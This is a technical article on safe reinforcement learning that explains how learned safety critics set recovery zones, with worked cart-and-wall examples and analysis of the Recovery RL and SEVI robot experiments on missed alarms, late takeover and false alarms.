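# Consequences of misestimating recovery zones in learned safe reinforcement learning

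## How a learned recovery zone works, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Some of the agent's errors can cause damage, such as breaking the robot. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that studies how to keep such errors rare, both during and after training.

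One family of methods divides control between a task policy and a recovery policy. The task policy is trained only to earn task reward. The recovery policy takes over when the task policy is about to do something dangerous, and steers the agent away from a constraint violation, which is any event the designers want to rule out, such as a collision, a fall or a toppled object. The combined behaviour is called the composite policy, and the situations in which the recovery policy has control make up the recovery zone.

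Engineers who have a good model of their system can calculate this zone. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) simulates the recovery policy forward from the state that the task policy would reach next, and lets the task policy act only if the simulation ends somewhere safe. Without such a model, the agent has to learn the zone from data, and the learned zone can be in the wrong place. Later papers either adopt or argue against the way *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) formulates the learned zone.

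### The safety critic and the switching rule

The central part of Recovery RL is the safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates how likely a violation is, weighted by how soon it would come. Let c be 1 if the current state s is itself a violation, and 0 otherwise. The critic's value Q then obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one moment to the value of the next:

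Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the composite policy takes there, and E is an average over chance. The risk discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a violation for each step it lies in the future. The value is 1 in the violating state, γ one step before a certain violation, γ² two steps before, and so on. The factor (1 − c) excludes anything after the first violation, because the episode ends there. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation on recorded transitions.

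The switching rule also needs a risk threshold, ε. When the task policy proposes an action a, the agent executes it if Q(s, a) is at most ε and otherwise executes an action from the recovery policy. The recovery zone is therefore the set of state-action pairs for which Q(s, a) exceeds ε. A robot beside a wall can be in the zone when the task policy proposes a step towards the wall but not when it proposes a step away. Thananjeyan and colleagues also consider a simpler critic that rates states alone, but with that critic the agent can switch to the recovery policy only after reaching an unsafe state.

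The recovery policy learns by minimising Q, so the same critic determines both when takeover happens and what the recovery policy does afterwards, and a mistake in the critic can harm both. After an intervention, the task policy's training data pair the action it proposed with the outcome of the recovery action that replaced it. The task policy therefore learns takeover as part of the environment's dynamics. For example, it learns that pushing towards the wall makes the cart brake.

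The threshold ε is a tolerated accident rate only if γ equals 1, because the critic's value is then the probability of a future violation. When γ is below 1, the value also depends on how soon the violation would happen, so γ and ε together determine how far away a danger can be and still trigger takeover. For one simulated navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3. A certain collision five steps away then has a value of about 0.33 and triggers takeover, but at six steps the value is about 0.26 and the task policy keeps control. A collision with a 50% chance of happening must be within two steps to trigger takeover. In their maze task, with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.15, even a certain collision triggers takeover only within two steps.

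Raising γ therefore makes the zone larger, but this helps only up to a point. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic for several discounts, higher values of γ gave earlier warning near obstacles, but at the highest setting the estimated risk spread over so much of the space that safe and unsafe regions were hard to tell apart. How much foresight an agent needs depends on the danger. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, a two-policy method with formal guarantees, mention a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance and a submarine that fails to resurface before its oxygen runs out. A discount that suits the car would keep the submarine's estimated risk near zero until very late. *RECREG* avoids this problem by giving every violation the same cost no matter when it occurs.

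Raising the risk threshold shrinks the recovery zone. This relationship is easy to get backwards because many papers describe the safe region instead. *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, triggers recovery when the robot first leaves a defined safe region, so widening that region shrinks the recovery zone. A recovery zone is "too small" when it leaves out dangerous actions (missed alarms), so the recovery policy takes over too late or not at all. It is "too large" when it includes harmless actions (false alarms), so the recovery policy takes over unnecessarily.

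### Why the right boundary depends on the recovery policy

A recovery zone is meant to hand over control while the recovery policy can still prevent a violation, so its correct boundary depends on what that policy can do as well as on where the danger is. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods that calculate the zone from a model, defines a policy's recoverable set as every state from which that policy keeps the system within its constraints for a fixed period and ends the period in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely. When outcomes are partly random, the set consists instead of the states from which the recovery policy in use avoids a violation with, say, 99% probability.

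Goodall and Belardinelli compare this set with a maximal one, the states from which the best possible policy would reach the same probability. Any actual policy's set lies inside the maximal set, since no policy can do better than the best one. Outside the maximal set, no policy can reach that probability. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a strict version of this, in which no fixed policy starting outside the set can stay safe for all time with certainty. Some states are inside the maximal set but outside the current recovery policy's set, so a better policy could recover from them but the current one cannot. If a designer draws the boundary from the physics of the environment alone, assuming ideal recovery, the task policy stays in control in these states, and the recovery policy takes over only when it can no longer recover reliably.

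Recovery policies also cannot always be ranked by the size of their recoverable sets. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) gives the example of a point mass moving in a plane with three possible fallback manoeuvres: brake to a halt, accelerate to one side, or accelerate to the other. Each manoeuvre gives a different safe set, even though the obstacles and dynamics are the same. Replacing braking with sideways acceleration adds some states to the safe set but removes others, because some situations are survivable only by stopping.

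A learned policy also changes during training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a car that must brake before an obstacle. After 50 training steps their policy ends in a collision, but after 10,000 it avoids the obstacle. They say the region where a policy is safe typically starts small and expands as training continues. If the recovery policy improves this way, a boundary that was right early in training will later be too cautious.

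Even a boundary drawn exactly at the edge of the recoverable set produces some unnecessary interventions. Kim and colleagues point out that the test checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the task policy would have stayed safe if left alone. A task policy that was about to brake hard is still overridden if the recovery policy brakes only gently. Such interventions seem to be unavoidable when the task policy isn't trusted, and they mean that a count of interventions overstates the number of accidents prevented.

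### A cart and a wall

A cart rolling towards a wall can illustrate the different errors. It moves at 2 m/s, and its recovery policy only brakes, at 4 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, the same formula that Yang and colleagues use for the boundary in their car example, so the cart needs 0.5 m. If the brakes take effect 0.1 s after the recovery policy takes over, the cart covers another 0.2 m and needs 0.7 m in total. At 1 m/s it would need only 0.225 m, so the correct boundary is a curve in distance and speed rather than a fixed distance from the wall.

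Now suppose the recovery zone begins 0.5 m from the wall, perhaps because the training data came from a simulator without the delay. The cart rolls 0.2 m before it starts to slow, has 0.3 m left, and hits the wall at √(4 − 2 · 4 · 0.3), or about 1.26 m/s. In this case of *late takeover*, the recovery policy braked as hard as it could and removed 60% of the cart's kinetic energy, but it started from a state outside its recoverable set. A log of the accident would still show the recovery policy in control at impact. Thananjeyan and colleagues warn that their own accounting counts a violation after a late alarm as an error of the recovery policy.

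Suppose instead that the zone begins at 2 m, whatever the cart's speed. The cart now stops 1.3 m from the wall and never hits anything. But if the task is to reach a mark 1 m from the wall, the cart can't complete it, even though a cart braking from full speed at the mark would stop 0.3 m short of the wall. The result is *a task policy that rarely acts*, at least where acting matters, and the number of collisions doesn't reveal this. The error also tends to persist, because every dangerous-looking proposal inside the zone leads to the same braking. The task policy therefore has nothing to learn from there, and the agent never tries the harmless approach that would show the critic to be wrong.

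The same cart can also get stuck while moving. If the recovery policy backs the cart away from the wall instead of stopping it, the cart leaves the zone, the task policy regains control and drives forward, and the recovery policy takes over again. This is *boundary switching*. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot moving back and forth this way in front of an obstacle between it and its target.

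Finally, suppose the boundary is back at the correct 0.7 m, but a new recovery policy brakes at only 3 m/s². The stopping distance rises to about 0.87 m including the delay. The wall, the cart and the zone are unchanged, but takeover at 0.7 m now ends in an impact at 1 m/s. This is *a violation under the recovery policy*. Either moving the boundary to 0.87 m or improving the brakes would prevent it. The accident can be described as late takeover if one regards the brakes as fixed, or as a weak recovery policy if one regards the boundary as fixed.

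That ambiguity exists only when the recovery policy is weak but still helps, because an earlier takeover then compensates for its weakness. A learned recovery policy can also do harm by sometimes pushing the cart towards the wall. Takeover then causes collisions that the task policy would have avoided, and a larger zone causes more of them. So a failure under the recovery policy's control can occur whether the zone is too small, too large or sensibly placed.

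### Where the errors come from

A formula gives the boundary for the cart, but there is no such formula for a robot that manipulates objects from camera images. Its critic must infer the boundary from examples, and informative examples are rare. For a task in which a gripper had to pull out one block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the critic with 20,000 recorded transitions, collected before training began. Only 363 of them, under 2%, contained a violation. The data for an image-based maze contained more, 3,466 out of 20,000. The researchers also had to stage these accidents, by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle or by adding noise to the gripper's movements close to the blocks, so the critic learned from the kinds of accident they thought to stage. Once the full system is running, it produces fewer new examples of violations as it gets better at avoiding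 them.

Function approximation adds its own error. The critic is a network that fits a smooth function to these examples, and the switching rule turns its output into a yes-or-no decision. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the values one step apart on either side of the threshold differ by less than 0.07, so an error of that size moves takeover by one step. If the cart's controller runs ten times a second, one step is 0.2 m, as much as the entire braking delay adds in the example. The error can also spread to other states, because the right-hand side of the Bellman equation contains the critic's own estimate for the next state. And because the recovery policy searches for actions with low estimated risk, it will tend to find those whose risk the critic has underestimated. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the higher estimate, which makes false alarms more likely.

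Unfamiliar states are a separate problem, because the critic returns a risk estimate even for a scene unlike anything in its data, and nothing ensures that this estimate will be high enough to trigger recovery. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training physical robots, therefore also has the recovery policy take over when the critic has too little support for its estimate.

The last source affects only critics that learn from the composite policy. Suppose the recorded data show only carts driven straight into the wall. With the settings above and steps of 0.2 m, the zone starts five steps out, at 1 m. Once training begins, the composite policy brakes at 1 m and the cart stops in time. Continuing for one more step from there no longer leads to a collision, so the critic's value for that step falls and the zone shrinks toward the wall. In principle, this continues until the recovery policy takes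 over at the last distance from which braking still works. A perfectly accurate critic would therefore leave almost no margin, and any underestimate after that would cause a crash.

Goodall and Belardinelli worry about the opposite error. The composite policy includes whatever risks the task policy still takes, and the critic counts those risks against states from which the recovery policy alone would be safe. The recovery policy may then take over unnecessarily. The two researchers propose rating an action by what would happen if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards and kept control. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because a discounted critic can also underestimate risk. At γ = 0.8, a violation that is certain to occur in ten steps has a value of only 0.11, which is below a threshold of 0.3, so the action is allowed.

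Wang and colleagues train their critic beforehand on an agent that moves at random, then freeze it. This gives the task policy a steadier target, but the critic measures the risk of random movement, which near an obstacle is presumably higher than the risk of competent movement. Thananjeyan and colleagues keep updating their critic, and concede that the task policy therefore trains in an environment whose rules can change within a single episode. Their informal argument that the task policy's improvement carries over to the composite policy assumes that those rules stop changing after the initial training, but the continued updates to the critic and the recovery policy keep changing them.

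## Recovery RL: which policy was in control when violations happened

The term "recovery zone" comes from the title of the Recovery RL paper, which Thananjeyan and colleagues first posted as a preprint in October 2020 and published in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in July 2021. The paper's most direct evidence on misplaced zones is a small table in the supplement that shows which policy was in control when the agent violated a constraint. Violations under the task policy mean that the critic missed the danger, while those under the recovery policy happened even though the critic had detected it.

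### The tasks and the overall results

The experiments cover six simulated tasks and one on a physical robot. In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, a point moves across a plane towards a goal and must not touch obstacles, walls or the edge of the workspace. Image Maze is a shorter maze that the agent sees only through images. In Object Extraction, a gripper must lift a red block from among other objects, and tilting any object by 15 degrees or more counts as a violation. In a second version, Dynamic Obstacle, the gripper must also avoid an arm that moves back and forth through the workspace. The physical task uses the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Working from images of 48 by 64 pixels, the robot must bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. In every task a violation ends the episode, so an early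 violation also prevents the agent from exploring what lies further on.

The critic and the recovery policy first learned from recorded transitions that included violations. The critic's data contained 455 violations in 8,000 transitions for Navigation 1, 778 in 8,000 for Navigation 2, 1,163 in 10,000 for Maze, 896 in 20,000 for Dynamic Obstacle, and 649 in 6,000 for the robot.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The *model-free* policy is a neural network that maps a state directly to an action and is trained to favour actions with a low critic value. The *model-based* policy uses a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. At each step, it tries candidate action sequences in that model (400 at a time in the tasks without images), searches for the sequence with the lowest total critic value over the next 5 to 15 steps, and starts to carry it out.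 The model-free policy depends entirely on how the critic ranks actions in the current state, while the model-based policy can also account for where an action leads.

The researchers compared Recovery RL with an agent that ignores violations and with five safe-learning methods that train a single policy to pursue both reward and safety. They scored each method by dividing its task successes by its violations, after adding one to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. They averaged results over 10 runs with different random seeds in simulation and 3 on the robot. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 80 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot. But the model-free version of Recovery RL did much worse than the model-based one in both Object Extraction tasks, and Recovery RL did not match the next best method's success rate in Dynamic Obstacle.

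SQRL, one of the comparison methods, uses the same critic and threshold as Recovery RL to reject dangerous actions, but it then draws another action from its own policy instead of calling a recovery policy. Recovery RL's better results suggest that handing control to a competent recovery policy helps beyond detecting dangerous actions. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because SQRL also trains its policy on a mixture of reward and risk.

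The choice of score also affects the recovery zones. The researchers tuned the risk discount and risk threshold to maximise the ratio of successes to violations, so the published settings balance success against avoiding violations. A designer who cared only about avoiding violations would probably have chosen a larger zone.

### The share of violations under the recovery policy

The table below gives the fraction of violations that happened while the recovery policy was active, with standard errors, from the revised version of Thananjeyan and colleagues' paper.

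| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| Object Extraction | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.98 ± 0.02 |
| Object Extraction, Dynamic Obstacle | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.06 |
| Image Maze | 0.72 ± 0.16 | 0.58 ± 0.06 |
| Obstacle avoidance on the robot | 0.00 ± 0.00 | not run |

The two Navigation tasks are missing because there were almost no violations to count. (The original table gives 1.00 for model-based recovery in Navigation 2, but according to its caption the agent never violated a constraint there.) Late recovery is also fairly easy in these tasks. The point has single-integrator dynamics, which means an action sets its velocity directly. It has little or no momentum, so a recovery policy that takes over one step before the wall can usually still turn away.

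In Object Extraction, almost every violation happened under the recovery policy. The critic placed nearly all the dangerous approaches inside the recovery zone, but the gripper still toppled a block. The unrounded figures for model-based recovery, a mean of 0.9834 and a standard error of 0.0166, are consistent with all the missed alarms coming from a single run. Maze shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

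On the robot, by contrast, every collision happened while the task policy was in control. These were all missed alarms at the moment of contact, so the recovery zone was too small where the robot collided, and the critic was the first thing to fix. If the collisions were foreseeable, the critic must have underestimated the risk by a wide margin. With the robot's discount of 0.55 and threshold of 0.05, the correct critic value one step before a certain collision is 0.55, eleven times the threshold. Even a 10% chance of colliding on the next step should have triggered takeover.

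Scarce data alone doesn't explain this. The robot's critic had 649 examples of violations, more than the 363 that sufficed for nearly complete detection in Object Extraction. But it had to detect danger from small images, and the Image Maze critic, which also used images, had more than five times as many examples. The robot's labels may also have been noisy. A neural network used motor currents and joint positions to detect whether the arm had touched something, and any contact it missed would have trained the critic to rate that place as safe.

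Dynamic Obstacle is harder to interpret because missed alarms and failed recoveries both contributed. The share of violations that happened under the recovery policy depends on how often recovery succeeds as well as on the critic, so its drop from 0.55 to 0.27 in the model-based runs doesn't necessarily mean the critic was worse. Suppose an agent meets 100 situations that would end in a violation without takeover, and the critic flags 80 of them. If the recovery policy fails in 20 of those 80, there are 40 violations, half of them under the recovery policy. If a better recovery policy fails in only 5, there are 25 violations and the share falls to 0.2, with the same critic. This may well be what happened in Dynamic Obstacle, since the model-based version did better overall there. It also ran with a lower threshold (0.25 instead of 0.35), which on its own should have produced fewer missed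 alarms.

The shares are also less stable than their standard errors suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, with three seeds per task, Thananjeyan and colleagues reported shares of 0.19 (model-free) and 0.17 (model-based) for Image Maze and concluded that the critic was the bottleneck. With ten seeds, the shares rose to 0.72 and 0.58, and the revised caption includes Image Maze among the tasks where most violations happen under the recovery policy. The shares for Dynamic Obstacle fell from 0.94 and 0.83 to 0.55 and 0.27. The published discounts and thresholds for these two tasks did not change between versions.

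The early averages may have rested on very few violations. The old model-based figure for Image Maze was a mean of 0.167 with a standard error of 0.167. Three runs would give those numbers if two had a share of zero and the third had a share of one half, which a run with two violations can produce. The other results changed less. The shares for Maze and Object Extraction were above 0.8 in both versions. The robot's share was also zero in the first preprint, although the physical task there was different and required the arm to stay out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

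### Late takeover or failed recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues call the high shares encouraging. They argue that the critic did predict the violations, so the same alarm could summon a human supervisor in environments where a recovery policy is very hard to learn. This only works if the alarm leaves the supervisor enough time to act, and the shares don't show whether it does. A violation after a late alarm also counts against the recovery policy, so the share could be 0.98 either because the gripper always had time to stop and the recovery policy chose the wrong movement, or because the blocks were already tipping at every takeover.

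A third possibility is that the critic correctly detects the need for recovery but gives the recovery policy too little information to avoid the violation. In the first preprint's caption, a high share meant that the critic was "likely relatively accurate". In the later version, it means only that the critic was accurate enough to detect that recovery was necessary, and the caption acknowledges that this may not have been enough to avoid the violation. For example, a critic that returns 0.6 for every possible movement near the blocks triggers takeover correctly, but a recovery policy that searches for the lowest value can't use it to choose a direction.

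In Object Extraction, the model-based recovery policy did much better than the model-free one, and the researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic. But the two versions also had different recovery zones, so the experiment can't show how much planning contributed. The model-free version used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, and the model-based one used 0.85 and 0.35. With those settings, the model-based version starts recovery six steps before a violation that is certain to happen, instead of four (by the calculation below). If only the recovery policy had differed, the result would have shown that at least some of the model-free failures started from states that were still recoverable.

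To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to record the state at each takeover. In a simulator, they can save that state and, if a violation follows, restart from it many times. If a strong reference controller, such as a planner that uses the simulator's true dynamics, also fails from there, takeover very probably came too late for any policy. If the reference controller succeeds where the recovery policy fails, a better recovery policy could have prevented the violation. The experimenter can then restart the recovery policy from states two, five or ten steps earlier. If its success rate climbs quickly, a larger zone would have helped even without a better policy, but if the rate stays low, moving the boundary would not help.

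Researchers can't return a physical robot to its exact state before a collision, but they could partly make up for this by counting the steps between the recovery policy's takeover and the impact. A violation one or two steps after takeover suggests that the recovery policy took over too late, while a violation after twenty steps of uninterrupted recovery suggests that the recovery policy is bad.

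### How much warning the published settings give

The settings themselves allow a rough estimate of the time available. As the previous section explained, a certain violation T steps away has a critic value of γ^T, and takeover happens when this exceeds ε. Taking logarithms gives the condition

T < ln ε / ln γ

The warning time is the largest whole number of steps that satisfies it. If the violation has a probability p below 1, the value is p · γ^T, and the condition becomes

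T < ln(ε / p) / ln γ

The following figures are calculated from the discounts and thresholds that Thananjeyan and colleagues published. The figures assume a perfectly accurate critic and were not measured in experiments.

| Task | Recovery policy | γ | ε | Warning, certain violation | Warning, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| Navigation 2 | both | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps | 2 steps |
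| Maze | both | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 1 step |
| Object Extraction | model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| Object Extraction | model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| Dynamic Obstacle | model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 2 steps |
| Dynamic Obstacle | model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 4 steps |
| Image Maze | model-free | 0.65 | 0.1 | 5 steps | 3 steps |
| Image Maze | model-based | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 4 steps |
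| Robot | model-free | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 3 steps |

These warning times are short. After the Maze alarm, a human supervisor would have two control steps to react to a certain collision and one to react to a likely one. A small critic error could also shorten the robot's five-step warning, because 0.55 to the fifth power is 0.0503, just above the threshold of 0.05. An estimate too low by 0.001 would reduce the warning to four steps.

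Uncertainty about a violation shortens the warning most when the discount factor γ is high. Halving the probability of a violation removes ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps of warning, which is one step at γ = 0.5, about three at 0.8 and more than four at 0.85. This is why the two Object Extraction settings both give two steps of warning when a violation has an even chance of happening, although they differ by two steps when it is certain.

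Even a perfectly accurate critic would let some risky actions through. If an action has probability p of causing a violation on the next step and carries no risk after that, its value is p · γ, so the recovery policy takes over only if p exceeds ε/γ. In Object Extraction with model-based recovery, this limit is about 0.41, so the task policy would keep control during an action with a 40% chance of immediately toppling a block. Some missed alarms may therefore result from the settings rather than from critic errors.

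I wouldn't rely on the warning times to explain the shares of violations that happened under the recovery policy. A step covers a different distance in each task, the tasks differ in many other ways, and Object Extraction has the highest share of all despite a fairly long warning. Some results do fit the explanation. Maze has the shortest warning and a high share, which is consistent with the recovery policy taking over late, and Dynamic Obstacle with model-based recovery has the longest warning and the lowest share of any simulated task.

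### Why not simply raise the discount?

Raising the discount toward 1 gives earlier warning of violations, which could reduce late takeovers. But the highest discount that Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted blurred the line between safe and unsafe states (see the previous section).

At a discount of 0.99, a certain collision 50 steps away still has a value of about 0.61, and with a threshold of 0.3 the critic flags states as unsafe up to 119 steps before the collision. Neighbouring steps differ by only 1% in value, whereas at a discount of 0.5 each step towards the collision doubles the value. A neural network can easily be wrong by several per cent, so at 0.99 its errors can shift the boundary by many steps in either direction. The offline data probably made the problem worse. The researchers had staged collisions from random starting points, so nearly every recorded path in the navigation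 tasks ended in one. A critic that barely discounts the future and learns from such paths is likely to rate almost any starting point as unsafe.

In the tasks without images, the published thresholds mostly rise with the discounts, from 0.15 at a discount of 0.5 to 0.35 at 0.85. The higher threshold partly offsets the extra warning that the higher discount provides. The image tasks combine fairly low discounts with very low thresholds. This may compensate for a critic that produces low estimates from images, though the researchers don't give a reason.

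Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested how much the threshold matters by varying it at each of three discounts on Object Extraction with model-based recovery, then counting successes and violations at the end of training. For a fixed discount, violations stayed relatively low and task performance held up over a range of thresholds. The three comparison methods they tested in the same way were more sensitive to their own main setting, the weight of the penalty for violations.

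This is reassuring for anyone choosing a threshold, but it is one task with one kind of recovery policy. It is also the task where nearly all violations happened with the recovery policy already active. If late takeover had caused most of them, lowering the threshold should have reduced them noticeably, because at a discount of 0.85 halving the threshold starts recovery about four steps earlier. The modest effect therefore suggests that timing wasn't the main problem in Object Extraction. This evidence is weak because "relatively few" violations is a comparison with other methods, which leaves room for some variation within Recovery RL.

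### Why the boundary has no margin

The warning time is an upper limit on how early a perfect critic can react to a certain violation. In Recovery RL, the critic will often react later than that. As the previous section described, a critic that learns from the composite policy lets the zone shrink until almost no margin remains. Whether takeover then comes in time depends on the warning time.

If outcomes are deterministic and the critic is exact, an action that the task policy proposes has the value 0 as long as the recovery policy could still prevent a collision from the resulting state, so the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the action's value is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the collision.

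If N is within the warning time, γ^N exceeds the threshold and the recovery policy takes over in the last state from which it can still prevent the collision. If N is longer, the action goes ahead, and the recovery policy takes over only later, when it can no longer prevent the collision. With an exact critic of the composite policy, the handover comes at the last moment or too late, but never early. A longer warning time protects against a late handover but does not make the handover any earlier than the last moment.

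The cart from the previous section illustrates both cases. It rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and needs 0.7 m to stop. Its controller runs ten times a second, so the cart covers 0.2 m per step, and the task policy always proposes to keep rolling. At 1 m from the wall, one more step leads to 0.8 m, where braking still works, so the value is 0 and the cart rolls on. At 0.8 m, one more step leads to 0.6 m, where braking fails, and the cart would hit the wall five steps after the decision. With the Navigation 1 settings, the value is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over and the cart stops 0.1 m from the wall. With the Maze settings, the value is far below the threshold of 0.15, so the recovery policy doesn't take over until the cart is 0.4 m away, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.55 m/s.

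If the cart's brakes sometimes slip, the critic's value rises gradually as the cart approaches the edge of the recoverable set, so a low threshold can trigger takeover a little earlier. An inexact critic can also overestimate the risk, and Recovery RL makes this more likely by using the higher of two estimates. Both effects can leave some margin before the edge, but neither lets the designer choose its size.

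The zone can shrink towards the edge even if the agent never tries the dangerous actions again. The offline transitions stay in the critic's training data, and each update rescores them as if the composite policy acted from the next state onwards. The critic can therefore come to rate a recorded step as harmless even though it once led to a collision.

It is unclear how much damage this does in practice. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran Object Extraction with the critic and recovery policy frozen after pretraining, which also stops the zone from shrinking. Performance got somewhat worse, so the updates helped on balance. But their measure combines successes and violations, so a shrinking zone could improve it by allowing more successes even while removing the margin. Skipping pretraining did much more harm. The model-based version still did well with 1,000 offline transitions instead of 20,000.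 If the smaller set had the same mix as the full one, it contained only about 18 violations.

The task policy can also make up for some of the missing margin by learning to avoid the boundary. On their project website, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe how the Maze agent at first heads straight for the goal and repeatedly triggers the recovery policy at the walls. By the end of training, it has learned the way through the maze and rarely triggers the recovery policy. A boundary without a margin is most dangerous early in training, when the task policy constantly reaches it and the recovery policy has had the least practice.

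## SEVI: a critic that misses danger in unfamiliar situations

In Recovery RL's experiment on a physical robot, every collision was a missed alarm. *SEVI*, by Shaekh Mohammad Shithil and Lantao Liu, studies this kind of failure. It gives several methods the same recovery policy and varies only the rule for calling it, so the methods differ almost only in their recovery zones.

### Three tasks, one recovery policy

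Two of the tasks are simulated. In block plucking, a robot arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block supported by the bottom one. In nut transport, the arm must carry a square nut to a peg and fit it on. Dropping the nut, carrying it out of reach or jamming it counts as a violation. The third task uses a physical Franka arm, which must pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. Entering a forbidden region of the board or pressing too hard counts as a violation.

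To train the recovery policy, people steered the arm by remote control from near-failures back to safer positions. Shithil and Liu collected 150 recordings of these corrections for each simulated task and 200 for the USB task. The policy learned to imitate them while favouring actions with low estimated risk.

The main baseline uses a *point-estimate* critic, which returns a single number for risk, as in Recovery RL. The researchers call this baseline "SQRL-style" because its critic is trained with SQRL's objective. Unlike the original SQRL, it calls the recovery policy when the critic raises an alarm.

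### Missed alarms and false alarms

Shithil and Liu first tested the critics purely as detectors, on separate test trajectories. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe trajectories that the critic flags; the rest are missed alarms. The true-negative rate is the share of safe trajectories that it does not flag; the rest are false alarms. A critic that flagged everything would have a true-positive rate of 1 and a true-negative rate of 0.

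They also tested the critics under distribution shift, meaning conditions that differ from the training data. They moved the camera and the stack in block plucking, changed the positions of the nut and peg, and put new objects and cables around the USB slot.

| Task | Conditions | Point-estimate: true positives | Point-estimate: true negatives | SEVI: true positives | SEVI: true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
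| Block plucking | familiar | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Block plucking | shifted | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Nut transport | familiar | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Nut transport | shifted | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| USB insertion | familiar | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| USB insertion | shifted | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

The point-estimate critic missed 42% of the unsafe USB trajectories in familiar conditions and 49% under shift. In nut transport it missed 77% even in familiar conditions, so unfamiliarity can't be the only cause. Shift increased its false alarms more than its missed alarms. In the USB task, false alarms rose from 19% to 35%. The critic therefore made the recovery zone too small in some places and too large in others.

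SEVI did better in every row, but it still missed 43% of unsafe USB trajectories and 52% of unsafe nut trajectories under shift. Its advantage in detecting danger in the USB task shrank from 24 percentage points in familiar conditions to 6 under shift. Most of its improvement in the unfamiliar USB scenes came from fewer false alarms.

These rates also give little information about timing because they count whole trajectories. SEVI's first alarm came earlier than the point-estimate critic's, by about a quarter of a second in the USB task and about half a second in block plucking. The researchers measured these times from the start of the episode, so the times don't show how long the recovery policy had before the violation.

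### Uncertainty as a second trigger

SEVI also calls the recovery policy when the critic has too little data behind its estimate. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had earlier made a robot hand control to a human whenever a state was either risky or unfamiliar. They argued that a learned risk estimate is reliable only near its training data. They measured unfamiliarity by training several copies of the robot's policy and checking how much their outputs differed. SEVI estimates uncertainty from a single pass through the critic, which took 2.6 milliseconds in the USB task, compared with 8.2 for an ensemble of five critics.

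SEVI uses an *evidential* critic, which learns from the same kind of Bellman target as Recovery RL's critic. Training first converts the target y, a number between 0 and 1, to log-odds, z = ln(y / (1 − y)). It then treats z as a draw from a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance. For each state and action, the network outputs four numbers that describe what this curve could be: m is the best guess of the mean, ν and α reflect how much evidence supports the guess, and β reflects the spread. Two quantities follow from them:

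risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

The training loss combines a term for fitting the targets with a penalty, |z − m| · (2ν + α), that grows with both the network's error and the amount of evidence it assigns to its prediction. The recovery policy takes over if the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For the USB task, the threshold is 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds for each task using 50 successful and 50 failed trajectories.

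Suppose the estimated risk of a push is 0.2, with β = 1 and α = 3. If ν is 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over despite the low risk. If ν is 10, the uncertainty is 0.05 and the task policy goes ahead.

The risk trigger needs this support because its threshold is high. With the critic's discount of 0.99, a violation that is sure to happen in the USB task reaches the threshold up to 42 steps (4.2 seconds) ahead, which is ample warning. But a violation with a 50% chance of happening has a value of at most 0.5, so even a perfect critic would not trigger a takeover for it on risk alone. The same is true in nut transport, where the threshold is 0.61.

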